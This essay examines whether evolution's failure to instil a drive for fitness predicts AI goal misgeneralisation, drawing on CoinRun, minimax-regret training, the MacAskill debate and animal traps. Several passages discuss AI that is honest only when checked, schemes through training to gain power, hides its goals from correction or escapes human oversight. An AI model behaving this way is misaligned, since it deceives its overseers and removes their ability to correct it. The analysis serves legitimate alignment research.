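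The evolutionary method did better in another of Qiu and colleagues' experiments. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Under evolution strategies this never happened, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick that works only at one setting of the weights does badly in the noisy copies, so the method tends towards solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

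That was a single, simple reward, and a penalty fixed the problem. The experiments also provide little evidence about goals, because nobody checked what the models would pursue in unfamiliar situations. They isolate one difference between evolution and gradient descent but leave out genomes, sex and lifetimes. And they began with models that gradient descent had already trained, which may be why 30 copies were enough.

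### Feedback once in a life or at every word

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a fictional optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, explains human desires by how little feedback evolution provided. In Simplicia's view, the only feedback was which gene variants became more common. Selection therefore favoured whichever drives led most easily to that result, and these depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can supply as much detail as they like. They look for a program that reproduces billions of examples, which she argues constrains the solution much more tightly.

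Selection gives less detailed feedback than the first stage of training a language model. In that stage, a passage of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gives the model 1,000 predictions to correct, and gradient descent traces the errors back to individual weights. When someone dies childless, selection cannot attribute the failure to their temper, their immune system or bad luck. It can only favour one variant over another across many lives.

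Later stages of training can be more like evolution, where a whole life gets one overall result. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, each score carries at most one bit of information. Qiu and colleagues say it is difficult to work out which tokens deserve the credit. Developers can rely less on Simplicia's contrast as more of a model's abilities come from long tasks with a single score at the end.

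People also get frequent feedback through pleasure and pain, but it is about a proxy and takes the place of sparse feedback about fitness. Developers make a similar trade when they can't wait to find out whether advice helped someone and instead ask a grader whether it looks good. Doomimir makes this complaint about chatbots, which he thinks seem to work well because training selected them for seeming good to people.

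More feedback also can't distinguish between two goals that agree on every example. In the maze with red doors, a developer could score every step the agent takes and still not learn whether it is heading for doors or for red things. Dense feedback should make an AI fit its training objective better in the situations the feedback covers. That closer fit rules out some of the cruder proxies, but it doesn't otherwise determine what the AI will do elsewhere.

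### How much fits through a genome

The human genome has about three billion DNA letters, and each carries two bits because there are four possible letters, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that much of this is repetitive and that it has to produce an entire brain. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to list, so it has to specify rules for growing and adjusting them. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets each weight directly. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

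Comparing the sizes of genomes and networks can mislead. Jacob Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, but he concedes that the comparison is awkward because language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for. A commenter replied that networks are so large mainly because big, dense tables of weights are easy to train and run, and that the part that produces the network's behaviour is probably much smaller.

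Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. Suppose each couple has eight children, of whom two survive and reproduce. Selection then keeps one in four, which adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per generation if offspring are copies of their parents and luck plays no part in who survives. In *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) based his estimate on the number of deaths needed to replace one variant with another. He estimated that the line leading to higher organisms had gained around 100 million bits over 500 million years, or well under one bit per generation.

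Sex can raise the limit a great deal. David MacKay (2003), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, models genomes as many sites, each good or bad, where every good site adds equally to fitness and only the fitter half of the population breeds. The population gains about one good site per generation through mutation alone, but with sex the gain grows with the square root of the number of sites. If there are 10,000 sites and half are good, individuals typically differ from the average by 50 good sites. The fitter half then averages about 40 more good sites than the whole population, and so do their children. The true figure will be lower, because real genes interact and some fit individuals die by chance.

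Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection could learn only a few bits per generation in our ancestors. They don't derive this figure, and MacKay's model suggests that it may be somewhat too low. But even 40 bits per generation would come to only 5 kilobytes in a thousand generations. They also claim that gradient descent learns more than selection does from the same number of batches, which seems very likely.

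A network with more capacity can absorb more of its training data, including more about what people want, and can also learn more special cases. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which a random guess would do about once in 10³⁰ tries. Training delivers far more than 100 bits, so capacity isn't the obstacle. He doubts that the training data contains the right 100 bits, while Simplicia suspects that less precision is needed.

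In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that the extra room let the language models of 2024 be mostly enormous collections of shallow patterns, though they admit that this was harder to say of the models of 2025. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it takes some 500 steps to produce a token. Reasoning models can get past this limit by writing out intermediate thoughts and reading them back. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how an organism is built, whereas training only adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

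### Was kindness just the cheap solution?

Critics of the evolution argument conclude that AI training should come closer to its target than evolution did, because its feedback is richer, its changes are more precise, and nothing has to pass through a genome. Yudkowsky and Soares use the last of these differences to argue that AI may turn out worse than people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, but a genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, with instructions on whom to betray and when. Genes that made people care about their friends were a much shorter way of getting the same behaviour. Honesty was similar, because people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. Gradient descent is also somewhat biased towards simple solutions, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this bias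 is far weaker. A network has space for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound like a friend in each situation without caring about anyone. They compare this to a sober person predicting what drunk people will say.

Some of their own evidence suggests that a small genome isn't enough to explain human kindness. Lions' genomes are also limited in size, yet lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. Humans must be kinder partly because of the way they lived, perhaps including their long dependence on people who could remember a betrayal. The supplement also mentions this and says that AI training lacks it. That is a separate reason to expect a different result from AI, but it doesn't show how much difference the genome made.

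Simplicia thinks networks generalise because they tend to learn simple functions. An AI that is honest only when someone might check needs everything an honest AI needs, plus a way of telling when it is safe to lie. If graders catch every lie, this extra machinery brings no extra reward, and even a weak preference for simplicity makes training less likely to produce it. If graders regularly miss a certain kind of lie and reward the answer, learning to recognise that kind increases reward, and a network has much more capacity than a genome to do so. The worry about capacity therefore depends heavily on how often graders are wrong.

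The optimists' inference and Yudkowsky and Soares's could both be right. More capacity and more feedback should bring an AI's behaviour closer to what its training rewards, while constraining the reasons for that behaviour less tightly. The reasons hardly matter if the system's circumstances never change. To find out how much they matter when circumstances do change, researchers could train networks of different sizes on the same imperfectly graded tasks and see whether the larger ones are more often honest only when honesty is rewarded.

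### Is the mismatch only a lag?

At 25 years per generation, *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 12,000 generations. About 480 have passed since farming began, and fewer than three since the contraceptive pill went on sale. People today may fail to maximise their reproductive fitness only because selection hasn't had time to adapt them to such changes. In that case, humans would be like a network given new data without time to train on it.

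European fertility began to fall about six generations ago, which is too little time for selection to make a rare variant common. A variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring than everyone else takes about 690 generations to spread from one person in a thousand to half the population, and one with a 10 per cent advantage takes about 72. In six generations, even the second variant would spread only from 1.0 to 1.8 people in a thousand.

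A tendency that already varies in the population can change faster. For one trait, the breeder's equation is

change per generation = heritability × selection differential,

where heritability is the share of the variation that parents pass on genetically, and the selection differential is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average, counting each parent once per child. Suppose people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical child then comes from a larger family than the typical adult has, because large families contain more children. The parents' average, weighted in this way, is 2 + 1.5² / 2 = 3.1, a differential of about 1.1. If the heritability of family size were 10 per cent, selection would add 0.11 children per generation, and an extra child would take about nine generations, or 225 years.

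The 10 per cent heritability is an assumption, and halving it doubles the time. There is better evidence that people with large families contribute more to later generations, as they did among the Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues followed. If inherited differences account for some of that, selection is now pushing fertility up. But worldwide fertility has more than halved in about sixty years, and selection on the scale of this example is far too slow to offset that. As long as the world keeps changing this quickly, human adaptation could lag behind indefinitely.

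Even if selection catches up, it need not make people want fitness itself. It might instead strengthen a fondness for babies or a dislike of contraception, either of which could stop promoting fitness when conditions changed again. Carlsmith imagines human technology staying at its present level while selection continues for far longer, and describes three kinds of people who might come to dominate.

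- Some would value the spread of their genes for its own sake.
- Some would value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible.
- Some would have other long-term goals, and would spread their genes in order to gain power for those goals later.

The third group corresponds to what he calls a scheming AI, which does well in training because this will help it gain power. Nobody could tell the three groups apart by counting their children. So even if selection completely closed the gap in behaviour, we wouldn't know whether people had come to want what it favours.

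Carlsmith has no firm view about which group would win, and he lists several ways the comparison is loose. Culture also shapes what people value, and people have no counterpart to an AI's chance of escaping its developers' control. He suggests a closer comparison, in which selection acts on whole brains that already understand all three options, instead of on genomes.

In the original version, the second group seems most likely, because many people already want children and selection would only have to strengthen a desire that varies among them. That advantage is smaller in the closer version, because a change in how a brain uses ideas it already has could move it into any of the three groups if it understands its situation. The outcome would depend on which change was smallest.

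## How much depends on the range of environments seen in training?

Training can favour one goal over another only in situations where the two lead to different behaviour, so adding more mazes with red doors would not correct an agent that heads for red things rather than doors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in situations ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. This is not inevitable, because a learner may favour the right goal for another reason, such as its simplicity.

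### Counting the informative cases

A case is informative if the proxy and the objective require different behaviour in it. If training contains N cases and a fraction e of them are informative, the learner will meet N × e informative cases on average. The table gives the results for a million cases. For the last column, we assume that an agent following the proxy gets full marks in uninformative cases and no marks in informative ones.

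| Share of cases that are informative (e) | Informative cases in a million | Chance of meeting none | Average score of the proxy-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 37% | 99.9999% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | practically 0 | 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | practically 0 | 98% |

At 2 per cent, the agent fails 20,000 times and still scores 98 per cent. If scores stop improving at around that level, training could end with this agent. More data of the same kind would add failures without changing its average score.

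In natural selection, each life is a training case, and the effect of a rare case also has to be large enough to outweigh chance. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably spread a variant whose average advantage is smaller than 1 / (2 × number of breeders). Geneticists often put the effective number of breeders among our ancestors at around 10,000, which makes the threshold about one in 20,000. If a situation arose in one life in a million, and a variant doubled its carrier's offspring in that situation, the variant's average advantage would be one in a million, a fiftieth of the threshold.

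Modern contraception did not exist in the ancestral environment. People could still avoid pregnancy by abstaining from sex or, less reliably, by withdrawal, so selection acted on some cases in which wanting sex and wanting children led to different results. But hardly anyone could have frequent sex for years, with almost no drawbacks, and be confident of not conceiving.

Every birth exposed parents' care for infants to selection, because a baby needs years of attention and parents could always neglect it. Selection had far fewer chances to act on the desire to conceive, because sex usually led to conception whether people wanted it or not. This would explain why parents today are generally devoted to the children they have yet choose to have only a few. The explanation is a guess that fits the facts, and selection may have favoured attachment to children already born for other reasons.

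### What varied in the human past

Over the past few million years, our ancestors lived through large changes in climate as ice sheets advanced and retreated many times and parts of East Africa alternated between wet and dry. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts has argued since the 1990s that this instability shaped human evolution by favouring individuals who could cope with change over those suited to one habitat. Before anyone farmed, people lived in rainforests, deserts and the Siberian Arctic.

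If Potts is right, selection trained humans on a wide range of environments, and their skills did carry over to new ones. The range was wide only in some respects, though. People needed different food and shelter in wet and dry centuries, but in both, couples who regularly had sex usually had children. However many times the climate changed, selection could not have acted on how people would use a reliable contraceptive.

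### Simulated evolution in changing conditions

Simulations give some idea of how varied past environments affect what selection produces. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved small logic circuits, which turn four inputs of 0 or 1 into a single output. Each circuit's genome was a string of bits that specified its wiring. Its fitness was the share of input combinations for which it gave the right output. One target was to output 1 if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed.

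Some populations faced this target throughout. For others, the target alternated every 20 generations between this one and a similar one, in which one "differed" became "were equal". The runs lasted 100,000 generations. Within a few thousand, the populations with changing targets could adapt to each switch with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Their circuits had developed separate parts for the separate subtasks, and a mutation in one part had little effect on the others. Populations from the constant environment needed about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when their target changed.

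Parter and colleagues then tested both kinds of population on targets that neither had evolved on. Some targets had one new subtask but otherwise kept the same structure. When the populations competed on these, descendants of the circuits with a varied history took over in about 70 per cent of runs. They won only half the time on random targets, which shared no structure with the past ones. The researchers also evolved RNA molecules towards particular folded shapes. A varied history helped with new combinations of familiar parts, but made no significant difference when one part was new.

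The varied history made the circuits adaptable, but they usually used more logic gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues kept the target constant and slightly favoured small circuits, most of the adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked how well selection in a few environments can prepare a population for others of the same family. They evolved a network of genes that controlled the body of an insect-like creature with four features, such as antennae and front wings. Each of eight environments had a different ideal body, built from a different combination of the same parts. The population evolved in only three of these environments, in turn, over 24 million generations.

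The results depended on how quickly the environments alternated. When they changed every two generations, evolution produced a single compromise body that was ideal for none of the three. When they changed every four million generations, the network became fixed on the first body it had evolved. At 40,000 generations, it could produce all three ideal bodies and three others that selection had never favoured, out of a family of eight. But it still produced the three that selection had favoured far more readily, and no rate of change yielded all eight.

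A small penalty on every connection between genes did yield all eight, by pushing the network towards fewer connections. Without the penalty, the network kept improving its match to the three past environments while its match to the whole family got worse. Machine learning researchers call this over-fitting, and they also remedy it by penalising complexity. Too high a penalty stopped the network from learning anything useful. So the number of environments was only part of what mattered in this simulation, because with a preference for simple networks, three environments were enough to yield all eight.

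The experiments show that selection can prepare a lineage for new conditions if they are built from the same parts as the old ones. But these simulated creatures have only shapes and outputs, and nothing that resembles a drive, so the experiments don't show whether an individual's goals would survive the change. Parter and colleagues' populations also kept evolving after the target changed, whereas people had to respond to the pill with the brains they already had.

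### Moving the coin

A network is a better subject for this question because researchers can test its behaviour after training has stopped. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agent that always ran to the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels had different layouts, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end.

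The researchers then trained agents on sets of levels where a few of the coins were placed at random. Moving only 2 per cent of the coins, or about 2,000 in 100,000 levels, made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and moving more coins helped further. The agent had learned to handle obstacles from the original 100,000 layouts, but those layouts contained no information about whether to prefer the coin or the wall.

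The coin had some effect even on the original agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often.

They also found that "reach the end of the level" was too simple a description of what the agent had learned. Their training method uses two connected networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, moving away from the place with the highest estimate. The network that estimates reward had learned to value the wall, while the one that chooses actions had learned to move right, a difference that nobody could have seen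 in ordinary levels.

Other experiments in the same work produced other proxies. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials that allowed a fair comparison. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learners pick up proxies that are simpler than the objective or that offer more frequent rewards, and that human desires arose in the same way.

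The variety an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that searched for cheese in the upper right-hand corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. A learner can extend the right goal well beyond the places it has seen, but nobody could have predicted from the CoinRun result that the mazes would need more variety.

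Variety in the rewarded levels may not be the only remedy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any information about reward there. According to its developers, it learned to go for the coin. The agent's learning method was designed to use the evidence in the new levels that the coin and the wall at the right-hand end were separate things.

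### Searching for the informative cases

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of informative levels, those in which proxy and objective disagree, much more finely. They tested shares from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, in three simple grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left-hand corner, so the proxy is to go to the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the task with keys and chests.

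In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until about 10 per cent of the levels were informative. In the dish task, the figure was about 1 per cent. So the 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Training for much longer in the dish task gave the agent many more informative levels but helped only slightly, so the share of informative levels seems to have mattered more than the number.

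A theorem in the same work explains why. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training ends with some agent whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. If no more than 2 per cent of the levels are informative, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet that standard. The theorem shows that training could produce such an agent, but not how often it would.

To deal with rare cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary is a program that looks for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. Regret is high when the mouse runs to an empty corner and misses the cheese, and close to zero when the cheese is in the corner. The adversary therefore keeps picking levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it, so nobody has to guess beforehand that the corner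 is the proxy. A second theorem shows that an agent trained to minimise its worst regret will not misgeneralise within the space of levels the adversary can choose from.

Real adversaries fell short of this ideal but often helped. In the corner task, all the adversarial methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were informative. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score for each, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. When the same adversary estimated the best score from past attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest task. Informative levels there contained few chests, so agents seldom got a high score by luck, and the adversary underestimated the best possible score.

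An adversary also can't pick a kind of level that doesn't exist. When there were no informative levels, the method succeeded only if the edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds.

Natural selection acted on fitness itself, so the training signal was never wrong, but our ancestors were never tested in situations they had not yet met, such as having access to contraceptives. AI developers can create millions of such situations, but their graders may be least reliable in the strange cases that an adversary finds.

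Training data for large models is also much more diverse than a set of CoinRun levels. A commenter under the *IABIED Book Review* thinks that, outside toy examples, there is seldom serious doubt about which solution scores best on the data. The commenter still thinks it is hard for developers to work out which goals their data favours, because as systems become more capable, it gets harder to guess how an AI with a given goal would behave, and so how well it would score. On this view, diverse data makes ambiguity like CoinRun's rarer but doesn't make the learned goal easier to predict.

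### What developers can do that selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill emphasised developers' advantages over evolution in his 2025 criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the comparison with evolution is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because developers will be trying to build systems that do what they were trained for in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in such conditions. He accepts that the comparison gives a layperson the gist of how training works, and that a system out of distribution won't automatically do what its makers trained it for.

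MacAskill lists several things that developers can do but evolution could not. They can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including some chosen to bring out bad behaviour. They can shape an individual mind in fine detail through training. They can look inside a network, at least partially, to see what it has learned. And they can train against a general desire to gain power or multiply, which natural selection strongly rewarded.

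Commenting under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 per cent as an example, and mentioned that he had previously given a range of 1 to 10 per cent. He takes the danger seriously but disagrees with the book's near-certainty.

A defender of the book answered that MacAskill had misread its structure. On the defender's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, along with examples from AI, to argue only that a single training run affects a system's preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. They then add that some of the resulting faults are hard to spot, some are hard to repair, and others appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built further AIs. MacAskill's points about testing and looking inside networks concern spotting faults, and his other two concern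 repairing them. The defender argued that none of these points makes the outcome of a single run easier to predict.

Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One asked which of MacAskill's points couldn't apply within a single training process, and doubted that a popular book had drawn such a fine distinction. This critic added that if the argument concerned only gradient descent on a fixed set of data, the book needed to connect it to how companies train models, with varied environments and people who inspect the results and make changes. Neither the critic nor the defender remembered the book doing so, but the defender thought the omission unimportant for a general audience, because readers who accept that strange goals are hard to detect, and that repairs often fail to carry over to new situations, can work out the rest.

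Another participant said that both sides were offering rough arguments, not proofs. If MacAskill finds the book's answer to an objection weak, he may reasonably leave that answer out of his summary of the book.

The defender is right that the book does not rest its conclusion on evolution alone. But the choice of environments does not fit the division between predicting a training run and repairing its results, because it changes what the run is likely to produce. Langosco and colleagues changed this by moving the coins before training began. An adversary that picks levels is also part of the run. Looking inside a finished network does belong with detection, so MacAskill's list includes both advantages that shape what training produces and advantages that help detect problems afterwards.

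How much the choice of environments helps depends on whether developers can include the cases that matter in training. They could in CoinRun, because moving a coin is easy. MacAskill's opponents think developers can't include the most important cases for advanced AI.

### Can anyone test for great power?

One contributor to the same discussion thinks the shift from foraging to technological civilisation was a special kind of change, because foragers had few options and could do little to alter their surroundings, whereas modern people have many new ways to satisfy old desires. An AI that went from answering questions to being able to seize control would undergo a similar change. The contributor considers it practically guaranteed that it would then find better ways to get what it wants without human oversight.

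The contributor also argues that no test can safely reproduce this change. Developers could increase an AI's power step by step, which is like testing a possibly rebellious general by giving him one battalion at a time. Or they could trick the AI into believing it had a chance to take over. The contributor compares this to telling someone they are now emperor of the galaxy and watching what they do. Nobody would believe it, so their behaviour would reveal little about what a real emperor would do.

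In the calculation, real opportunities to take control make up a zero share of training, and adding other data can't raise that share. Simulated opportunities add informative cases only if the system can't tell that they are simulated, or would behave the same way if it could. Loyal and disloyal generals both obey while they command a single battalion, so their obedience at that stage doesn't show which of them are loyal. MacAskill's proposal to train against power-seeking has the same limit, because it acts only on power-seeking that appears in training.

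This doesn't imply that disaster is practically guaranteed. An AI with great power would have better ways of getting what it wants, but that is dangerous only if it wants something its developers would object to. Whether it does may depend on cases that developers can test. The agent that had seen coins in the last fifth of the level found them everywhere else too. If ordinary situations separate concern for people from its proxies thoroughly enough, that concern might carry over to situations where the AI has far more power. But the maze agent suggests that a learner may need much wider experience than anyone expects.

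The human case gives some support to gradual testing. People gained control over reproduction in stages, and families were shrinking long before the pill. An observer able to change human drives would have had several generations of warning. The warning was visible because couples had no reason to hide small families from natural selection. An AI that expected its developers to correct its goals might have a reason to hide those goals.

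## What do other animals and selective breeding show?

Humans are only one of the species that natural selection produced, and people have changed the surroundings of many others within a few generations. Selective breeding adds a different kind of case, because a breeder decides what to select for and can compare the result with what they wanted.

### Bottles, roads and solar panels

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an artificial object can trigger an instinct more strongly than the natural object does. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus. For example, an oystercatcher, a shore bird, will leave its own egg and try to sit on a much larger model egg. Real nests never contained eggs that big, so a preference for bigger eggs did no harm there and selection did not set an upper limit on it.

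An evolutionary trap arises when an animal's surroundings change and a cue that used to guide it well now leads it to a bad choice, although a better one is available. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and dimpled, and the brown bottles had small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on the ground, two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles, and none left until someone removed it. A smooth wine bottle of a different brown attracted none.

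Mayflies and many other aquatic insects find water by its reflection, in which the light waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane. Some artificial surfaces polarise light in this way more strongly than streams do. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings for this reason, and the eggs die. In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that solar panels polarised reflected light almost completely, compared with about 30 to 70 per cent for water. Mayflies showed egg-laying behaviour above the panels more often than above surfaces that polarised light less, including water. Dividing the panels with white lines made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects.

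*Evolution of the polycrisis* adds examples of insects that fly to lamps and seabirds that can't tell floating plastic from plankton. It also points out that researchers who study people usually call the same thing a mismatch, as when people overeat sugar where it is plentiful.

These cases make it much less likely that proxies are peculiar to humans. Selection has given very different animals responses to cues, and the responses persist when the cues no longer indicate what they once did. Horváth's result also suggests that some failures are predictable, since anyone who knew how mayflies find water could have guessed that a shiny black panel would attract them.

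But a woman who takes the contraceptive pill knows what it does, so she isn't making the beetle's mistake. A beetle probably has no idea of a female beyond a certain colour and texture, so it is hard to say whether it mistakes the bottle for a female or simply wants things with that colour and texture. The evolution argument is about systems that understand their situation and still pursue something other than what training favoured. Beetles and mayflies don't understand their situation, so the animal cases are little evidence of what such a system would do.

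### How often do animals cope?

Published failures are a poor guide to how common failure is, because journals publish reports of beetles trying to mate with bottles but not of beetles finding females. Ecological traps are also hard to prove, since researchers have to show that animals like a habitat at least as much as another available one and that they survive or breed less well there. When Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reviewed the literature in 2006, they found only a few solid examples.

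Biologists have since reported many more cases. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes many species preferring inferior habitats in environments new to them. *Rapid environmental change in games* notes that some animals respond well to rapid human-made changes, while others fall into traps. A common hypothesis for both results is that animals still respond to cues in ways that evolved in their ancestral surroundings. They cope if those responses happen to work in the new environment and otherwise do badly. Biologists can use this hypothesis to forecast how an animal will fare only if they know which cue it relies on.

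We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports without also counting the changes that caused no trouble, which researchers have little reason to record. The reports may also miss some of the worst failures, because the species that responded worst may have disappeared before anyone studied them.

Learning helps some animals escape a trap, but only if they get a second chance. An insect that lays all its eggs on a road and then dies can't learn from the mistake. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolution experiment, explains why the source of a preference also matters. If animals inherit a preference for a habitat that has become bad, the trap can last a long time. If they instead prefer whatever habitat they grew up in, a few will end up in the better place by accident, and their young will grow up preferring it and leave more offspring.

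Intelligence also seems to help. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions and found that species with large brains for their body size established themselves more often. This gives some support to Cannell, who expects intelligence to serve reproduction more often than it undermines it. But birds in a new region still have to find food and avoid predators, and nothing there lets them enjoy mating without laying eggs. The study therefore shows that skills carry over to new environments, which Soares also expects of AI, but it hardly tests whether goals do.

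### Foxes and dogs

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness near Novosibirsk, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. According to a 1999 account by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, testers offered each cub food while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the cub was six or seven months old. The researchers limited the foxes' contact with people and didn't train them, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect inheritance. They usually bred from no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

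The tamest foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18 per cent of the cubs in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. Trut writes that a few foxes escaped from the farm for some days and all came back. These escapes were about the closest the experiment came to an out-of-distribution test, but a hungry fox that had always lived in a cage might return for reasons other than affection.

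Some of the foxes also had features common in domestic animals, such as white patches and curly tails. The experiment became famous as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces a whole set of changes. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding stock back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Early photographs show friendly foxes and foxes with spotted coats. Belyaev had therefore started with foxes that were already partly domesticated, and some of the supposed side effects predated his experiment.

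Despite the criticism, the selected foxes did become far tamer than other farm foxes, which is the finding that matters most here. The criticism does make how quickly they changed less impressive, and it fits a remark in *The Standard Analogy* that breeding works only with traits already present and is too slow to build new ones. Simplicia, the optimist in that dialogue, can't imagine breeding an animal that speaks perfect English, although gradient descent produces fluent models from random weights.

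Dogs have undergone thousands of years of selection, most of it unplanned. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. The wolves had lived with people almost constantly since soon after birth, and the dogs had had less human contact. Even so, the dogs were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. Other researchers have found that eye contact with owners raises the hormone oxytocin in dogs but not in hand-raised wolves.

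Breeders have less control over finer points of character. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues analysed owners' surveys of more than 18,000 dogs and sequenced the DNA of about 2,000 of the dogs. They reported in 2022 that breed accounted for only about 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. Drives that breeders did instil can also be triggered by the wrong things. A collie whose ancestors gathered sheep may chase cars or try to herd children. Its herding drive, like the taste for sugar, is a proxy that has outlasted its purpose.

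### Breeding that went wrong

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that this can fail because the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, pecking and cannibalising their neighbours.

Suppose a cage holds nine hens and a peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year. A bully lays 20 more but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. In a cage with one bully, she lays 220 eggs and the others lay 195 each, so a farmer who compares individuals will choose her, even though the cage's total has fallen from 1,800 eggs to 1,780. If all nine are bullies, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40, so she lays 180 and the total is 1,620. In any mixed cage, a bully lays 25 more eggs than a peaceful hen, but each added bully lowers the total by 20.

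The commercial strain Dekalb XL partly followed this pattern. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that its egg production rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection, while deaths from aggression and related injuries rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. But *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* mentions a study of other lines in which hens that converted feed into eggs efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones. Selecting for production can therefore increase aggression, but does not always do so.

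In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group, instead of selecting individual hens. Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
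| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Chance that a living hen laid on a given day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since the days survived doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens in shared cages survived about as well as unselected hens kept alone, of which 9.1 per cent died. Muir didn't include a line selected individually, so the experiment doesn't directly compare selecting groups with selecting individuals, though people often describe it that way. It also had no unselected hens in shared cages, so we can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from breeding.

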